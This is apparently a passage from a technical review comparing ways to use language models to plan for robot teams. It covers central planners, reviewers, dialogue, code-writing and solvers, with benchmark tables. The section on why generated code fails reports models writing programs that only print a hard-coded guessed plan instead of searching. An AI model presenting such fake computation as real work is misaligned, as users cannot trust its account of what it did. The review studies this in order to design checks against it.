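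Answers with fewer routes have fewer chances to contain an error. With the first prompt, 12% of one-route answers contained an illegal move, such as driving into a wall. If each of nine routes carried the same independent risk, 68% of complete plans would contain at least one illegal route. The program had to reject the whole answer if any route was illegal, even if the others were legal. In the nine failed runs with the shorter limit, 34 of the last 45 answers were illegal. One of those runs ended after five answers with every robot still at its start. Its first answer had three illegal routes, its fourth was legal but scored 2,092, which was worse than not moving the robots at all, and its fifth had one illegal route.

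The score also lets the planner improve a plan in stages. Getting a robot to its goal adds more to the score than avoiding one collision does, so the program accepts a new route that reaches the goal but crosses another robot's path. A later answer can remove the collision, and the program rejects any repair that replaces it with another carrying the same penalty. The railway puzzles had no partial score, so that loop could not keep the better of two failed layouts.

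Repairing one route at a time can still fail to reach a valid plan. In the corridor with one bay, suppose the current plan sends A and B straight at each other, at a cost of 2 + 2 + 100 = 104. In the valid plan, A uses the bay and B waits a step, for a cost of 4 + 3 = 7. But changing only A's route gives 4 + 2 + 100 = 106, and changing only B's gives 2 + 3 + 100 = 105, so the program rejects both changes. The planner has to be able to change both routes at once. A sensible compromise is to start with one route per answer and allow two, for the robots in conflict, when single changes stop helping.

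In most of the stalls in the experiment, the planner simply failed to find a route that would have worked. With the first prompt, six of the 30 runs that replaced one, two or three routes at a time ended with a single collision. In all six, a new route for one robot would have removed the collision without delaying that robot, but the planner gave 90 answers without finding such a route. Half of its edits only added or removed waits, which doesn't help when two robots meet head-on. Another 20 answers removed the collision, but each created a new one.

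The first prompt gave full positions only for the robots in a reported collision, so the planner had to infer the other robots' movements from their commands. The revised prompt listed every robot's position at every time step and added labels to the map. When Ilin and Richtárik retested the planner on the six stalled situations with this prompt, 21 of 60 answers improved the plan, including at least one in each situation.

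The method is slow, since the one-route planner with the revised prompt averaged about ten minutes per run. Asking three copies of the model at once and keeping the best answer cut this to five and a half minutes, with 19 of 20 runs safe. These results come from one model, and a stronger one might write nine good routes at once. On a second map, the one-route planner was safe in 19 of 20 runs.

### When to stop and what to do instead

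A record of the robots' earlier positions catches some stalls, and it catches more if it also includes the team's progress, such as the number of boxes delivered. Osama and colleagues used a counter that resets to zero whenever the shared record of the puzzle changes and otherwise rises by one each round. When the counter reaches a low threshold, the planner has to make a new plan, and at a higher threshold the run ends. For robots, the counter should instead reset when they complete a subgoal or get closer to their goals than at any earlier point, because moving back and forth also changes the state. In BoxLift, a failed lift should also reset the counter if it gives the planner new information about a box's weight.

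Repeating an action can be correct, since a robot may have to wait several steps in a row. In *M-Plan* (2026), any repeated action in the history triggers a hint in household and shopping tasks, but only an immediate repeat does in formal planning tasks. The system also pauses its hints when the next one would be the same as the last.

Retries need a limit for the whole run as well as for each step. With five retries per step, the planner can make six calls per step, or 180 over 30 steps, and a program that restarts failed runs can exceed that. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) traces endless loops to feedback paths that no effective limit covers. The success rate of each attempt in past logs can help determine how many retries to allow. If the third attempt almost never works, there is little reason to allow a fourth and fifth.

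When attempts keep failing, changing the method is more likely to help than changing the wording. Ilin and Richtárik told the nine-route planner to work more efficiently and allowed it three times as many failures before stopping, but it still produced only one safe plan in ten runs. Asking for a single route raised the number of safe plans to nine. A program could first add the moves that are compatible with the other robots' orders, then ask the planner to change only one robot's orders, and finally pass the conflict to a conventional solver.

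The program also needs a safe default for when all of this fails. Ordering every robot to stay is safe on a grid if they are already in separate cells, but stopping only the robot with the faulty order can cause a new collision, as in the corridor. Fast vehicles need room to brake, and two robots carrying a table have to keep holding it or put it down together. Steps spent standing still make no progress, so they should count towards the limit that ends the run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent that gives up report what it completed and why it stopped, and save its state so that someone can resume the task.

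## One planner, a planner with reviewers, or a discussion among robots

When one model plans for a whole team, additional models might catch its mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2023 by comparing a central planner with three arrangements in which each robot has its own model.

### One step in each arrangement

On the nine-cell floor, the best first move for both robot A and robot B is to the centre, where they would collide. The 2023 checker would not catch this. The four arrangements might handle this step as follows.

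1. Central planner: one model writes "A: right, B: down". The checker accepts the answer and the robots collide.
2. Dialogue: A's model proposes moving right. B's model reads the proposal and can either pass the turn on or end the discussion by writing orders for everyone. If it notices the clash, it writes "A: right, B: stay".
3. Dialogue from a central proposal: a planner first writes "A: right, B: down", and the robots' models then discuss this proposal in turn.
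4. Central planner with local reviewers: the planner writes "A: right, B: down" and each robot's model comments on its own order. B's model objects, so the planner changes B's order to "stay". Only robots with something to do take part, so A's model alone reviews the new version. It agrees, and A moves.

Dialogue was the established method at the time. In Mandi and colleagues' system, each robot has its own model, and a model can end the discussion only after all of them have taken a turn. The model that takes the last turn writes the plan. If the plan fails a check, all the models receive the error message and start another round.

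In the tests by Chen and colleagues, every model received full information about the environment and the robots. The reviewers could therefore point out something the planner had overlooked, but they had no information that the planner lacked.

### GPT-4's results in 2023

Each success rate in the table comes from 40 trials with GPT-4.

| Environment | Central planner | Planner with reviewers | Dialogue from a central proposal | Dialogue |
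|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 75% | 82.5% | 52.5% | 25% |
| BoxNet2 | 27.5% | 57.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 15% | 62.5% | 5% | 0% |
| BoxLift | 90% | 100% | 67.5% | 52.5% |

Over all 160 trials, the planner with reviewers succeeded 76% of the time, the planner alone 52%, dialogue that started from a central proposal 33%, and dialogue alone 19%. The four methods ranked in this order in all four environments.

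The 2023 result was a win for only one of the two hybrid designs. The other, which started a dialogue from a central proposal, worked better than dialogue alone but worse than simply carrying out the central planner's orders. *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, a 2026 paper on teams that defend a perimeter, overstates the result by summing it up as a win for hybrid designs.

The dialogues failed partly because they went on too long. Models repeated what others had said or kept proposing the same action. Each model also had to read all the earlier comments. If 32 robots each contribute 100 tokens per round, the comments alone reach 9,600 tokens after three rounds, more than the 8,192 this version of GPT-4 could handle.

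With small teams, the central planner did about as well as the planner with reviewers in most environments, but it fell behind as teams grew. In the Warehouse environment, it did worse at every team size.

Reviewers improved the results of the weaker model, GPT-3.5, but not enough to match GPT-4 alone in any environment. They raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 12.5% to 27.5% in BoxNet1, from 0% to 5% in BoxNet2, from 0% to 10% in Warehouse and from 12.5% to 20% in BoxLift.

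### What the extra models cost

The next table compares the number of model calls and tokens with those of the central planner alone. The figures are approximate and cover only successful runs.

| Environment | Planner with reviewers | Dialogue from a central proposal | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 2.4 times the calls, 2.2 times the tokens | 2.7 and 3.4 | 8.5 and 12 |
| BoxNet2 | 3.4 and 5.2 | 8.2 and 9.3 | No successes |
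| Warehouse | 5.5 and 9.2 | 8.5 and 14 | No successes |
| BoxLift | 15 and 22 | 19 and 25 | 37 and 50 |

One round of review takes one call for the planner and one for each robot with an order, so a team of ten needs at most 11 calls per round. In BoxLift, the planner with reviewers averaged about 27 calls per time step, which means it usually went through several rounds.

Adding reviewers increased token use less when it shortened the plan. Chen and colleagues also ran a three-dimensional simulation in which robot arms put coloured boxes into matching bowls. With three arms, the planner with reviewers used 3.3 times as many tokens as the planner alone. With six, it used only 11% more, because the planner alone took about 35% more steps.

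### What the history ablation shows

The researchers also varied what the planner with reviewers received about earlier steps.

| Environment | No history | States and actions | States, actions and full dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet1 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 75% |
| BoxNet2 | 27.5% | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| Warehouse | 45% | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| BoxLift | 0% | 100% | 90% |

The drop from 100% to 0% in BoxLift occurred because the planner had no record of failed lifts. In the other environments, the current state contains everything needed to choose the next move, but the history still helped, perhaps by stopping the planner from undoing its earlier moves.

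Chen and colleagues describe results with full dialogue as a bit worse than with states and actions alone. The difference was 7.5 to 10 percentage points in three environments but 25 points in BoxNet2. They suggest that long dialogues dilute the important information. The 3,500-token limit on the prompt may also contribute, because old dialogue takes up space that could hold more earlier states and actions.

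If the published BoxNet1 runs used the released code, the planner alone had no history, and the fair comparison is with the ablation in which the planner with reviewers had none either. In that comparison, the planner alone succeeded in 30 of 40 trials and the planner with reviewers in 31. Missing history can't explain the gap in Warehouse, where the planner with reviewers reached 45% without history and the planner alone reached 15%.

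### Whether a collision checker could replace the reviewers

With reviewers, 38 more of the 160 trials succeeded. Of these, 31 were in BoxNet2 and Warehouse, the only environments where collisions are possible. In one published example, the robots' models detect that two orders would cause a collision, and the planner changes them. An ordinary program could have detected the same collision without using any tokens.

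The comparison did not include a planner with a collision checker, so the reviewers may have been doing a job that a few lines of code could do. The 2024 path-finding tests make this more likely, because GPT-4 Turbo worked with such a checker and left only one faulty step uncorrected. A checker would probably have closed much of the gap in 2023, but the researchers don't break down the failures by type, so it is impossible to say how much.

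In the three-dimensional simulation, where collisions were unlikely, both arrangements succeeded in every run, but the reviewers still shortened the plans for six arms. In BoxLift, which has no collisions, the planner alone took about 80% more steps than the planner with reviewers. A collision checker would not have found those extra steps. The planner might have found them by writing a second draft, but nobody tested this with the same number of tokens.

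In 20 runs per task, Mandi and colleagues compared their dialogue system with a GPT-4 central planner that had all the robots' information. They applied the same checks to both, including one for collisions.

| Task for the robot arms | Central planner | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Pack groceries | 82% | 44% |
| Arrange a cabinet | 90% | 75% |
| Sweep the floor | 100% | 95% |
| Make a sandwich | 96% | 80% |
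| Sort cubes | 70% | 93% |
| Move a rope | 50% | 65% |

The central planner averaged 81% and dialogue 75%, a much smaller gap than the one Chen and colleagues found. Two likely reasons are the shared checker and the small teams of two or three robots, whose discussions stay short. When the robots weren't told why checks failed, dialogue averaged only 56%, even with twice as many rounds to finish the task.

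Dialogue did better than the central planner at sorting cubes, where each arm can reach only part of the table and the arms have to pass cubes along. The central planner made mistakes when it tried to satisfy every arm's limits at once, which suggests that a planner can overlook a constraint even when all of them are in its prompt.

The 2026 driving study by Khatana and colleagues also used one checker for both arrangements. Two vehicles each had to visit two, five or nine places on a shared road network and return to their starting points without coming too close to each other. In one arrangement, a single model planned both routes. In the other, each vehicle had its own model, and the models exchanged draft routes. When the checker reported a conflict, one model wrote a new route while the other kept its own.

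The central planner took less time, though the difference shrank as the number of places grew. With two vehicles, fitting separate routes together added more time than shorter prompts may have saved. The study doesn't include success rates in its text, so it is better evidence about planning time than about reliability.

The map format, which affected how often routes were valid, also complicates the comparison. With neighbour lists, both arrangements found routes of similar length. The researchers also tested the central planner with raw coordinates, but they report the separate planners only with neighbour lists. Comparing the central planner's coordinate results with the separate planners' results would therefore mix the effect of the map format with that of the arrangement.

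Letting only one vehicle's model replan can also fail when both routes have to change, as in the corridor with one bay.

### Several complete plans

A program can ask several models to plan for the entire team instead of giving each robot its own model. Li and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B on their 157 path-finding maps. In the debate method, three copies of the model each wrote a complete joint plan, read the other two plans, and kept or revised their own. A majority vote then chose the final plan.

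| Method | Robots that reached their goals | Tokens relative to one plan |
|---|---|---|
| One plan | 69.7% | 1.0 |
| One plan, revised up to twice after a model's comments | 75.2% | 2.4 |
| Vote among three independent plans | 72.9% | 3.0 |
| Debate among three planners | 77.3% | 5.1 |
| Debate with assigned opposing roles | 67.5% | 5.8 |
| Three plans, each reviewed by five models | 77.1% | 8.6 |
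| Merging the points that the planners endorsed | 78.7% | 8.5 |

The second method most resembles a planner with a reviewer. It achieved almost three-quarters of the gain from debate with less than half the tokens. Forcing one model to argue against another's plan did more harm than good, perhaps because the arguing model had to find an alternative even when the first plan was sound.

A cheaper option is to have several models plan independently and keep the best plan. When three models planned this way, the share of robots that reached their goals was 11.6 percentage points higher with the best plan than with the plan chosen by vote. Voting is a poor way to choose a path-finding plan because two good plans seldom match exactly. All three plans were identical only 3.5% of the time.

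A program could instead simulate all three plans and keep the best, without any discussion. This would have brought about 84.5% of the robots to their goals (72.9 + 11.6), more than any method in the table, for about three times the tokens of a single plan. After a debate, the three plans were identical 58% of the time, and keeping the best would have brought only about 79.5% of the robots to their goals. The debate made the plans more alike and seems to have lost some of the best ones.

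Li and colleagues found the same pattern across six kinds of task, with final answers rarely improving on the best first proposal. Discussion mostly brought weak proposals closer to the strongest one, and it sometimes made strong ones worse. It is therefore less useful when a program can identify the best proposal, as it can for collisions, capacities and arrival times.

### When a leader helps

Other tests use a looser form of central control, in which a leader sends instructions but each agent's model still plans its own actions. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) compared this setup with agents that never communicate and with agents that discuss their plans in a fixed order. The agents gathered materials and made tools in a simulated world. Some jobs required cooperation, such as mining iron, which took three agents with the right tool acting at the same moment. Each run had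 a time limit, so talking left less time for work.

The table shows average scores over five runs.

| Team | No communication | Leader | Discussion in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4 | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 147 | 39 | 29 |
| 3 agents, Llama 4 Scout | 30 | 24 | 18 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4 | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| 6 agents, Llama 4 Scout | 33 | 51 | 20 |

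Discussion came last in all six comparisons, as it had in 2023. The environment could not advance until every agent had spoken, and six GPT-5.4 agents completed 21 steps with discussion and 68 without communication.

A leader raised the score only for the two weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 4 Scout, and only in their larger teams. The gain is clearer for Llama 4 Scout, because GPT-5.4-mini's scores varied so much between runs that its gain could be chance. In teams of three, a leader lowered the score for every model, including these two.

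In teams of three agents running GPT-5.4, the strongest model tested, adding a leader cut the average shortfall in required tools and materials by more than half, from 0.24 to 0.11. But the team completed about a third fewer steps and earned a third of the score it did without one. In teams of three GPT-5.4-mini agents, adding a leader raised the shortfall from 0.23 to 0.57. According to Yang and colleagues, weak leaders assigned jobs that the workers didn't yet have the tools to do, but the workers followed these orders.

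In a second test, which is closer to the grid tasks in earlier sections, agents push blocks across a floor. A block of weight three moves only if three agents push the same side together. Adding a leader raised the score from 1 to 6 with six GPT-5.4 agents but lowered it from 3 to 0 with six GPT-5.4-mini agents. These figures appear to come from single runs, so they are only weak evidence that a capable leader helps more when most jobs require several agents at once.

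Both tests measure leadership under time pressure. A true central planner writes all the orders in one call, without interrupting workers or waiting for their replies, so the loss of time in *COOP²* doesn't directly apply to it. In CoCoBench, a central planner that chose every action did better than separate agents.

### The case for separate planners

*DynaHMRC* provides the strongest evidence for having each robot plan separately. Robots of up to four types, including drones and mobile arms, searched rooms for objects, packed trays and made sandwiches. At the start, each robot's model described what the robot could do, proposed a division of labour and voted for a leader. Each model then chose its robot's actions based on what that robot had observed, and the team held discussions at fixed intervals.

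With GPT-4o, this system of separate planners succeeded in about 80% of tasks with two or three types of robot and 86% with four. COHERENT, the central planner used for comparison, succeeded in 65% of tasks with two types, 53% with three and 56% with four. The gap was larger when the goal changed partway through a task. With three types of robot, the separate planners then succeeded in 74% of tasks and COHERENT in 36%.

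The researchers argue that the advantage comes from more than shorter prompts. A central planner works from a summary of the whole team's situation, in which details such as a failed grasp or a blocked route can be lost or go out of date. With separate planners, the misjudgement that left COHERENT's whole team idle might have stopped only one robot.

The results for lost robots are less impressive. When a robot dropped out without warning, the separate planners with GPT-4o succeeded 60% of the time on average and COHERENT 56%, though COHERENT did better in one of the four team changes tested. Separate planners therefore had little advantage here, even though coping with lost members is often given as a reason to avoid central control.

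The separate planners also depended on some central guidance. When the researchers removed the leader from a version that used a small model trained for these tasks, success fell from 85% to 72%. The best version was therefore a hybrid in which a leader divided the work and each robot chose its own actions.

Planning separately for each robot shortens each prompt but doesn't necessarily reduce the total number of tokens. Calls to the small trained model averaged 1,099 tokens, and calls to COHERENT averaged 2,227. But COHERENT plans for the whole team in one call. If each of three robots needs its own call to the small model, the three calls use about 3,300 tokens for the same step. The shorter prompts still help a model that loses track of long inputs.

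The prompts are also long if every model receives the whole map. In *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026), three agents had to find and defuse bombs in a building, with a shared chat and a full text description of the building. OpenAI's o4-mini earned the maximum score of 90 in buildings with up to 16 rooms, but 83 with 53 rooms and 20 with 100 rooms. Even in the largest building, 90% of its actions were valid, so most of the trouble was finding efficient routes and coordinating the search. The 100-round limit also left less slack in larger buildings.

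Separate planners make mistakes that a central planner can avoid more easily. In *DynaHMRC*, a mobile robot put an object within reach of a fixed arm and then picked it up again while the arm was reaching for it. Robots also made requests that their teammates couldn't carry out, such as asking a table-mounted arm to open a distant refrigerator. The models often sent the same message several times.

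### Which arrangement suits which task

A central planner is the natural choice when robots share a tight space or have to combine their strength, because one model can take every order into account before any robot moves. It needs a capable model and an up-to-date description of the whole team. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) makes the same point and notes that coordination then depends entirely on the central model. GPT-3.5's results in 2023 illustrate this dependence.

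Before adding reviewers, a developer should add a program that checks plans against the stated rules. Reviewers are worth trying if faults remain that no program can test for, or if a robot's model has information that the planner lacks, such as a camera view of a blocked shelf. The 2023 tests did not include the second case, although it may be the best reason to have a reviewer for each robot. Reviewers have to finish before the robots can move, so they suit slow tasks better than fast ones.

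Separate planners make more sense when robots explore different places, their jobs rarely interfere, and conditions change faster than a central planner can collect reports. They still need a way to settle conflicts. A shared checker can find a clash between two draft plans, but someone has to decide which robot gives way, and sometimes both plans have to change. On the evidence so far, discussing every step is the weakest way to settle these conflicts, at least for teams of more than two or three robots.

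Researchers have done little testing of what happens when a central planner fails outright. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that such a failure can affect the whole team. *DynaHMRC* removed robots during tasks but did not cut the team off from its central planner. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) calls for comparisons in which networks deteriorate and agents drop out. Until there are more such comparisons, each robot in a team that relies on a central planner needs a safe fallback for when orders stop arriving, such as stopping or finishing its current job.

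Different parts of a large team can use different arrangements. *Leveraging Adaptive Group Negotiation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models* (2026) forms a small group of robots for each part of a task and lets the groups plan in parallel. In a warehouse, one planner could direct the four robots at a crowded loading dock while robots in distant aisles plan for themselves. The groups would have to change as robots moved, because the dock's planner would need to account for any robot that entered.

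## Having the model write code or call a solver

In the arrangements so far, a language model chose the robots' moves, and other models or programs at most criticised them. A model can instead have a program search for the plan, since the program adds up capacities and compares positions without mistakes.

### Three ways to divide the work

The model can write a search program that outputs a plan for the task, or translate the task into a formal language for an existing solver. It can also improve a conventional planner in advance. The improved planner then directs the robots without a language model.

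| The model's job | Guaranteed rules | Where errors can still enter |
|---|---|---|
| Write a search program | Those the program tests correctly | A misread task, a bug, or a search that takes too long |
| Translate for a solver | All the rules in the translation | A wrong or missing rule, object or goal |
| Improve a planner in advance | Those that a separate, unchanged validator enforces | Slower planning, or a simulator that differs from the real site |

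A solver guarantees only that its plan satisfies the model's translation of the instruction. In BoxLift, for example, a group of robots can lift a box only if their total capacity exceeds its weight. Two robots with capacities of 1.5 and 2.5 therefore can't lift a box that weighs 4.0. If they are the only robots free and the model writes "at least" instead of "more than", the solver sends them anyway. Checking the plan against the same translation wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the checker needs a separately written version of the rules.

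### A search program for two boxes

The earlier lifting example had robots with capacities of 1.5, 2.5 and 5.5 and boxes weighing 3.0 and 5.0. A model might write this Python program for it:

```python
from itertools import product

capacity = {"A": 1.5, "B": 2.5, "C": 5.5}
weight = {"light box": 3.0, "heavy box": 5.0}
jobs = ["idle", "light box", "heavy box"]

best_count, best_plan = -1, None
for choice in product(jobs, repeat=len(capacity)):
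    plan = dict(zip(capacity, choice))
    lifted = 0
    for box in weight:
        group = [r for r in plan if plan[r] == box]
        if sum(capacity[r] for r in group) > weight[box]:
            lifted += 1
    if lifted > best_count:
        best_count, best_plan = lifted, plan
print(best_plan)
```

The program tries all 27 assignments, counts the boxes each one lifts and keeps the one that lifts the most. It prints the only assignment that lifts both boxes, which puts A and B on the light box and C on the heavy one. No robot can be given two jobs, because `plan` holds exactly one for each.

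The same program would be too slow for the largest BoxLift tasks, where trying every assignment would take almost four months at a million per second. The faster method described earlier would take seconds, but the model has to generate that method itself.

Repeating the program until no boxes are left doesn't always give the shortest plan either. For example, a team of robots with capacities of 6, 2 and 2 might have to lift two boxes of weight 5 and three of weight 1. If the team lifts the three light boxes first, it then needs a separate step for each heavy box, making three steps in total. It needs only two steps if it lifts one heavy box in each, alongside light ones.

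### Models that write and check their own code

In *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner*, Chen and colleagues gave one model three roles. It wrote a program to find the plan, wrote a second program to check the result, and then either accepted the answer or wrote advice for another attempt. A conventional script also checked the code for signs of real computation, such as loops and searches. After three rounds, the latest answer became final. A program that ran for more than 50 seconds failed.

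The researchers tested seven kinds of task, with 140 cases of each. The table shows success rates for the two from the 2023 tests. The "one program" column gives the results without advice or revision.

| Model and task | Direct answer | One program | Up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BoxLift | 7.1% | 75.7% | 86.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BoxNet | 67.1% | 32.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o, BoxLift | 6.4% | 9.3% | 17.6% |
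| GPT-4o, BoxNet | 27.5% | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Mistral Large, BoxLift | 2.9% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Mistral Large, BoxNet | 76.4% | 73.6% | 82.1% |

Most of Claude's gain on BoxLift came from writing a program at all, and the extra rounds added 11 points. GPT-4o and Mistral Large gained little from the same method, so the result depends heavily on how well a model programs. All three models date from 2024.

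On BoxNet, Claude did better without code. The paper doesn't explain why, but BoxNet has no capacities to add up and, in the version tested, no collisions, so code is less useful and can still contain bugs. The paper also reports that the required output format strongly affected how often code succeeded.

Across all seven tasks, the method raised GPT-4o's average from 13.9% to 52.3% and Claude's from 26.6% to 63.9%. In one task, drones had to pass through a hole one at a time while staying a safe distance apart. GPT-4o's success rate on that task rose from 15.7% to 62.1%, which suggests that code can help with avoiding collisions as well as with arithmetic.

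The researchers also ran 20 trials with two real robot arms, 20 with three simulated arms and 20 with six simulated arms. Direct answers succeeded in 45%, 20% and 0% of these trials, respectively, and the full method in 100%, 100% and 95%. Direct answering did better in a similar simulation from 2023, where GPT-4 always succeeded when it planned one step at a time.

### Why generated code fails

The model can guess a plan, hard-code it as a list, and write a program that prints the list without doing any search, so running the program adds nothing over asking the model for the plan directly.

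The paper illustrates this with a task in which a robot rearranges stacks of blocks. The first program just printed a series of moves. The model's feedback on its own program was to use a real search, so it next wrote a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it goes before trying another. That program ran out of time. The third used A* search, which tries the most promising positions first. On this kind of task, GPT-4o succeeded 0.4% of the time with one program and 48.2% with up to three rounds.

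Removing the checking program lowered GPT-4o's average across the seven tasks from 52.3% to 42.7%, and removing the script that looks for real computation lowered it to 41.3%. The checking program can still miss errors because the same model writes it. If the model has misread a rule, both programs may contain the same mistake.

In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to advise a larger one on when to use code and when to reason in text. They saw the same faults. In a puzzle that asks for 24 from the numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13, GPT-4o gave (3 × 8) − (13 − 5) as the solution and wrote a program to calculate it, but the expression equals 16. One of its BoxLift programs never stopped running.

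The next table gives CodeSteer's scores on 100 cases of each task.

| Method | BoxLift | BoxNet |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 69 | 37 |
| GPT-4o, always with code | 68 | 1 |
| GPT-4o with CodeSteer | 77 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1, text only | 92 | 43 |
| OpenAI o1, text only | 95 | 45 |

The BoxLift scores may include credit for partly completed tasks, so they aren't comparable with those in the previous table. With 100 cases, CodeSteer's gain on BoxLift and its loss on BoxNet could both be due to chance. Its benefit was much clearer across all 37 tasks, where its average normalised score was 86.4, compared with 53.3 for GPT-4o alone.

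Using code raised GPT-4o's success rate on BoxNet from 27.5% to 68.3% in one study and lowered it from 37% to 1% in the other. The 1% score seems more likely to come from a mismatch between the program's output and the expected format than from bad planning, although neither paper tests this. The two reasoning models did better than every GPT-4o method on both tasks without running any code, so a developer with a strong reasoning model should test its direct answers before adding code.

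### Translating instructions for a solver

A solver comes with a tested search algorithm, so the model only has to describe the problem. *PIP-LLM* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. A PDDL description consists of a domain, which lists the possible actions with their conditions and effects, and a problem, which lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. In *PIP-LLM*, an engineer writes the domain by hand and the language model writes only the problem.

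PIP-LLM then works in four stages:

1. Two checking components test the problem's syntax and the resulting solution, and the model can revise its translation up to a fixed limit.
2. A conventional planner finds a plan for the team as a whole, such as "move six units of product 3 from shelf 2 to shelf 3", without naming any robots.
3. A program works out which steps depend on earlier ones and which can run in parallel.
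4. An integer program, a set of equations and inequalities with whole-number unknowns, assigns robots to each step.

In the last stage, *xᵢ* is 1 if robot *i* takes part and 0 otherwise, *cᵢ* is its travel distance, and *qᵢᵤ* is its level of skill *u*. A step that needs level *yᵤ* of each skill requires

Σᵢ *qᵢᵤxᵢ* ≥ *yᵤ* for every skill *u*.

Among the groups that meet this condition, the solver picks the one whose longest trip is shortest, breaking ties by least total travel. Suppose an object needs a lifting level of 1.2. Two robots with level 1.0 are 1 and 2 metres away, and one with level 2.0 is 5 metres away. The solver sends the two weaker robots, because their longest trip is 2 metres rather than 5.

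Shi and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o on 89 household tasks. "Complex" tasks involve robots with different skills, and "vague" tasks leave out details, as in "It is very bright and we do not need light".

| Method | Several jobs | Complex | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| SMART-LLM, language model only | 71% | 26% | 0% |
| LaMMA-P, separate PDDL plan for each robot | 93% | 78% | 52% |
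| PIP-LLM | 93% | 87% | 68% |
| PIP-LLM without the hand-written domain | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| PIP-LLM without checks on the translation | 68% | 43% | 32% |
| PIP-LLM with a language model assigning robots | 93% | 87% | 68% |

As the last row shows, the integer program shortened the trips but didn't raise the success rate. On complex tasks, the longest trip averaged 5.8 with it and 7.0 without it. The translation determined success, and the hand-written domain mattered most. The simulator can't show two robots carrying an object together, so the researchers inspected those plans by hand.

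In a second test, 12 robots rearranged products on four shelves. PIP-LLM ran each of ten commands ten times and succeeded in 94% of the runs. The other systems succeeded only on the one command that took a single move. PIP-LLM's success rate fell to 80% and 70% on the two commands that contained deliberate misspellings. GPT-4o sometimes treated "prodcut3" as a new product or "shelve4" as a new shelf. A program could catch this error by comparing every name in the translation with the warehouse's inventory.

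The domain guarantees that a shelf has enough stock and the destination has enough room, and the integer program guarantees that the required skill levels are met. Neither includes the robots' routes, so a separate path planner is needed to prevent collisions.

### A scheduler for robots with different skills

Rivera, Byrd and colleagues (2025), in *FLEET*, had the language model supply more of the description. From an instruction and a short profile of each robot, it writes a list of jobs with durations and dependencies. It also scores how well each robot suits each job, from 0 to 1. A solver then assigns jobs and start times under four rules:

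- each job goes to exactly one robot
- the robot has the required skills
- a job starts only after the jobs it depends on have finished
- a robot does one job at a time

The solver mainly minimises the makespan, with smaller weights for each robot's finishing time and for poor matches between robots and jobs. It stops after a set time, for example 120 seconds, and uses the best schedule it has found. If it has found none, the robots bid for jobs in an auction.

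The first rule prevents double assignment, but it also means the schedule can't assign two robots to one lifting job, so FLEET would need a different formulation for BoxLift.

Two-robot teams worked on tasks from PARTNR, a collection of household instructions, with results averaged over GPT-4o and a smaller open model.

| Method | Any order | Different skills | Fixed order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
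| Separate language model planners | 32% | 25% | 26% | 28% |
| Scheduler, no suitability scores | 41% | 27% | 49% | 39% |
| Auction with suitability scores | 56% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| FLEET, scheduler and scores | 56% | 67% | 53% | 59% |
| SMART-LLM, central planner without a solver | 56% | 60% | 56% | 57% |

The scheduler helped most when jobs had to happen in order, and the suitability scores helped most when robots had different skills. But FLEET's lead over SMART-LLM is only two points, which could easily be chance unless each score comes from thousands of tasks. The results are therefore good evidence that a solver improves separate planners, but weak evidence that it improves on a central planner.

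Even when the schedule respected every listed dependency, the robots completed only 53% of the tasks with a fixed order. The failures must have come from dependencies the model left out or got wrong, or from robots that failed to carry out their jobs.

The choice of formal language also affects performance. *M3P-R1* (2026) trained a small model to write integer programs for motion planning, including routes for several drones. It outperformed a system that used GPT-5.2 to translate tasks into PDDL, and the paper attributes this to brittle symbolic descriptions. PDDL is better suited to discrete facts, such as which shelf holds a product, than to positions in continuous space.

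### How many robots path-finding solvers can handle

For path finding, the classic exact method is conflict-based search. It first finds each robot's shortest route separately, then looks for a conflict. On the nine-cell floor, A and B both enter the centre in step 1, so the search splits into two branches, one barring A from the centre at that step and the other barring B. In each branch, only the barred robot needs a new route, and waiting one step avoids the conflict. The search always continues with the branch whose routes take the least total time, so its first plan without conflicts is optimal. The number of branches can grow exponentially with the number of conflicts.

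*An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) found that plain conflict-based search could handle up to 24 robots on an empty 8-by-8 grid and up to 68 on an empty 32-by-32 grid. *AOC-CBS* (2026) tested versions for robots that move in continuous time, without shared time steps. The exact version accepts only an optimal plan, while the other returns a valid plan early, with a limit on how far it can be from optimal. The table gives the team size at which each version still solved half the scenarios within 30 seconds.

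| Map | Optimal plan | Any valid plan |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, 16 by 16 | 22 robots | 76 robots |
| Rooms, 64 by 64 | 7 | 91 |
| Maze, 128 by 128 | 6 | 70 |
| Random obstacles, 64 by 64 | 33 | 181 |

On a warehouse map, the second version solved every scenario with 300 robots, while the exact version solved none with 135.

Faster methods give up the guarantee of a shortest plan. In PIBT, one of the most widely used, robots choose their next moves in order of priority. If a robot wants a cell that another occupies, the occupant inherits its priority and has to move first. If the occupant has nowhere to go, the first robot tries another cell. LaCAM adds a search over the positions of the whole team. *Late Autumn* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that PIBT and LaCAM plan for hundreds of robots in milliseconds. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo needed 15 to 30 seconds to plan a single step for teams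 of at most 16 robots.

### Finding conflicts between separately written plans

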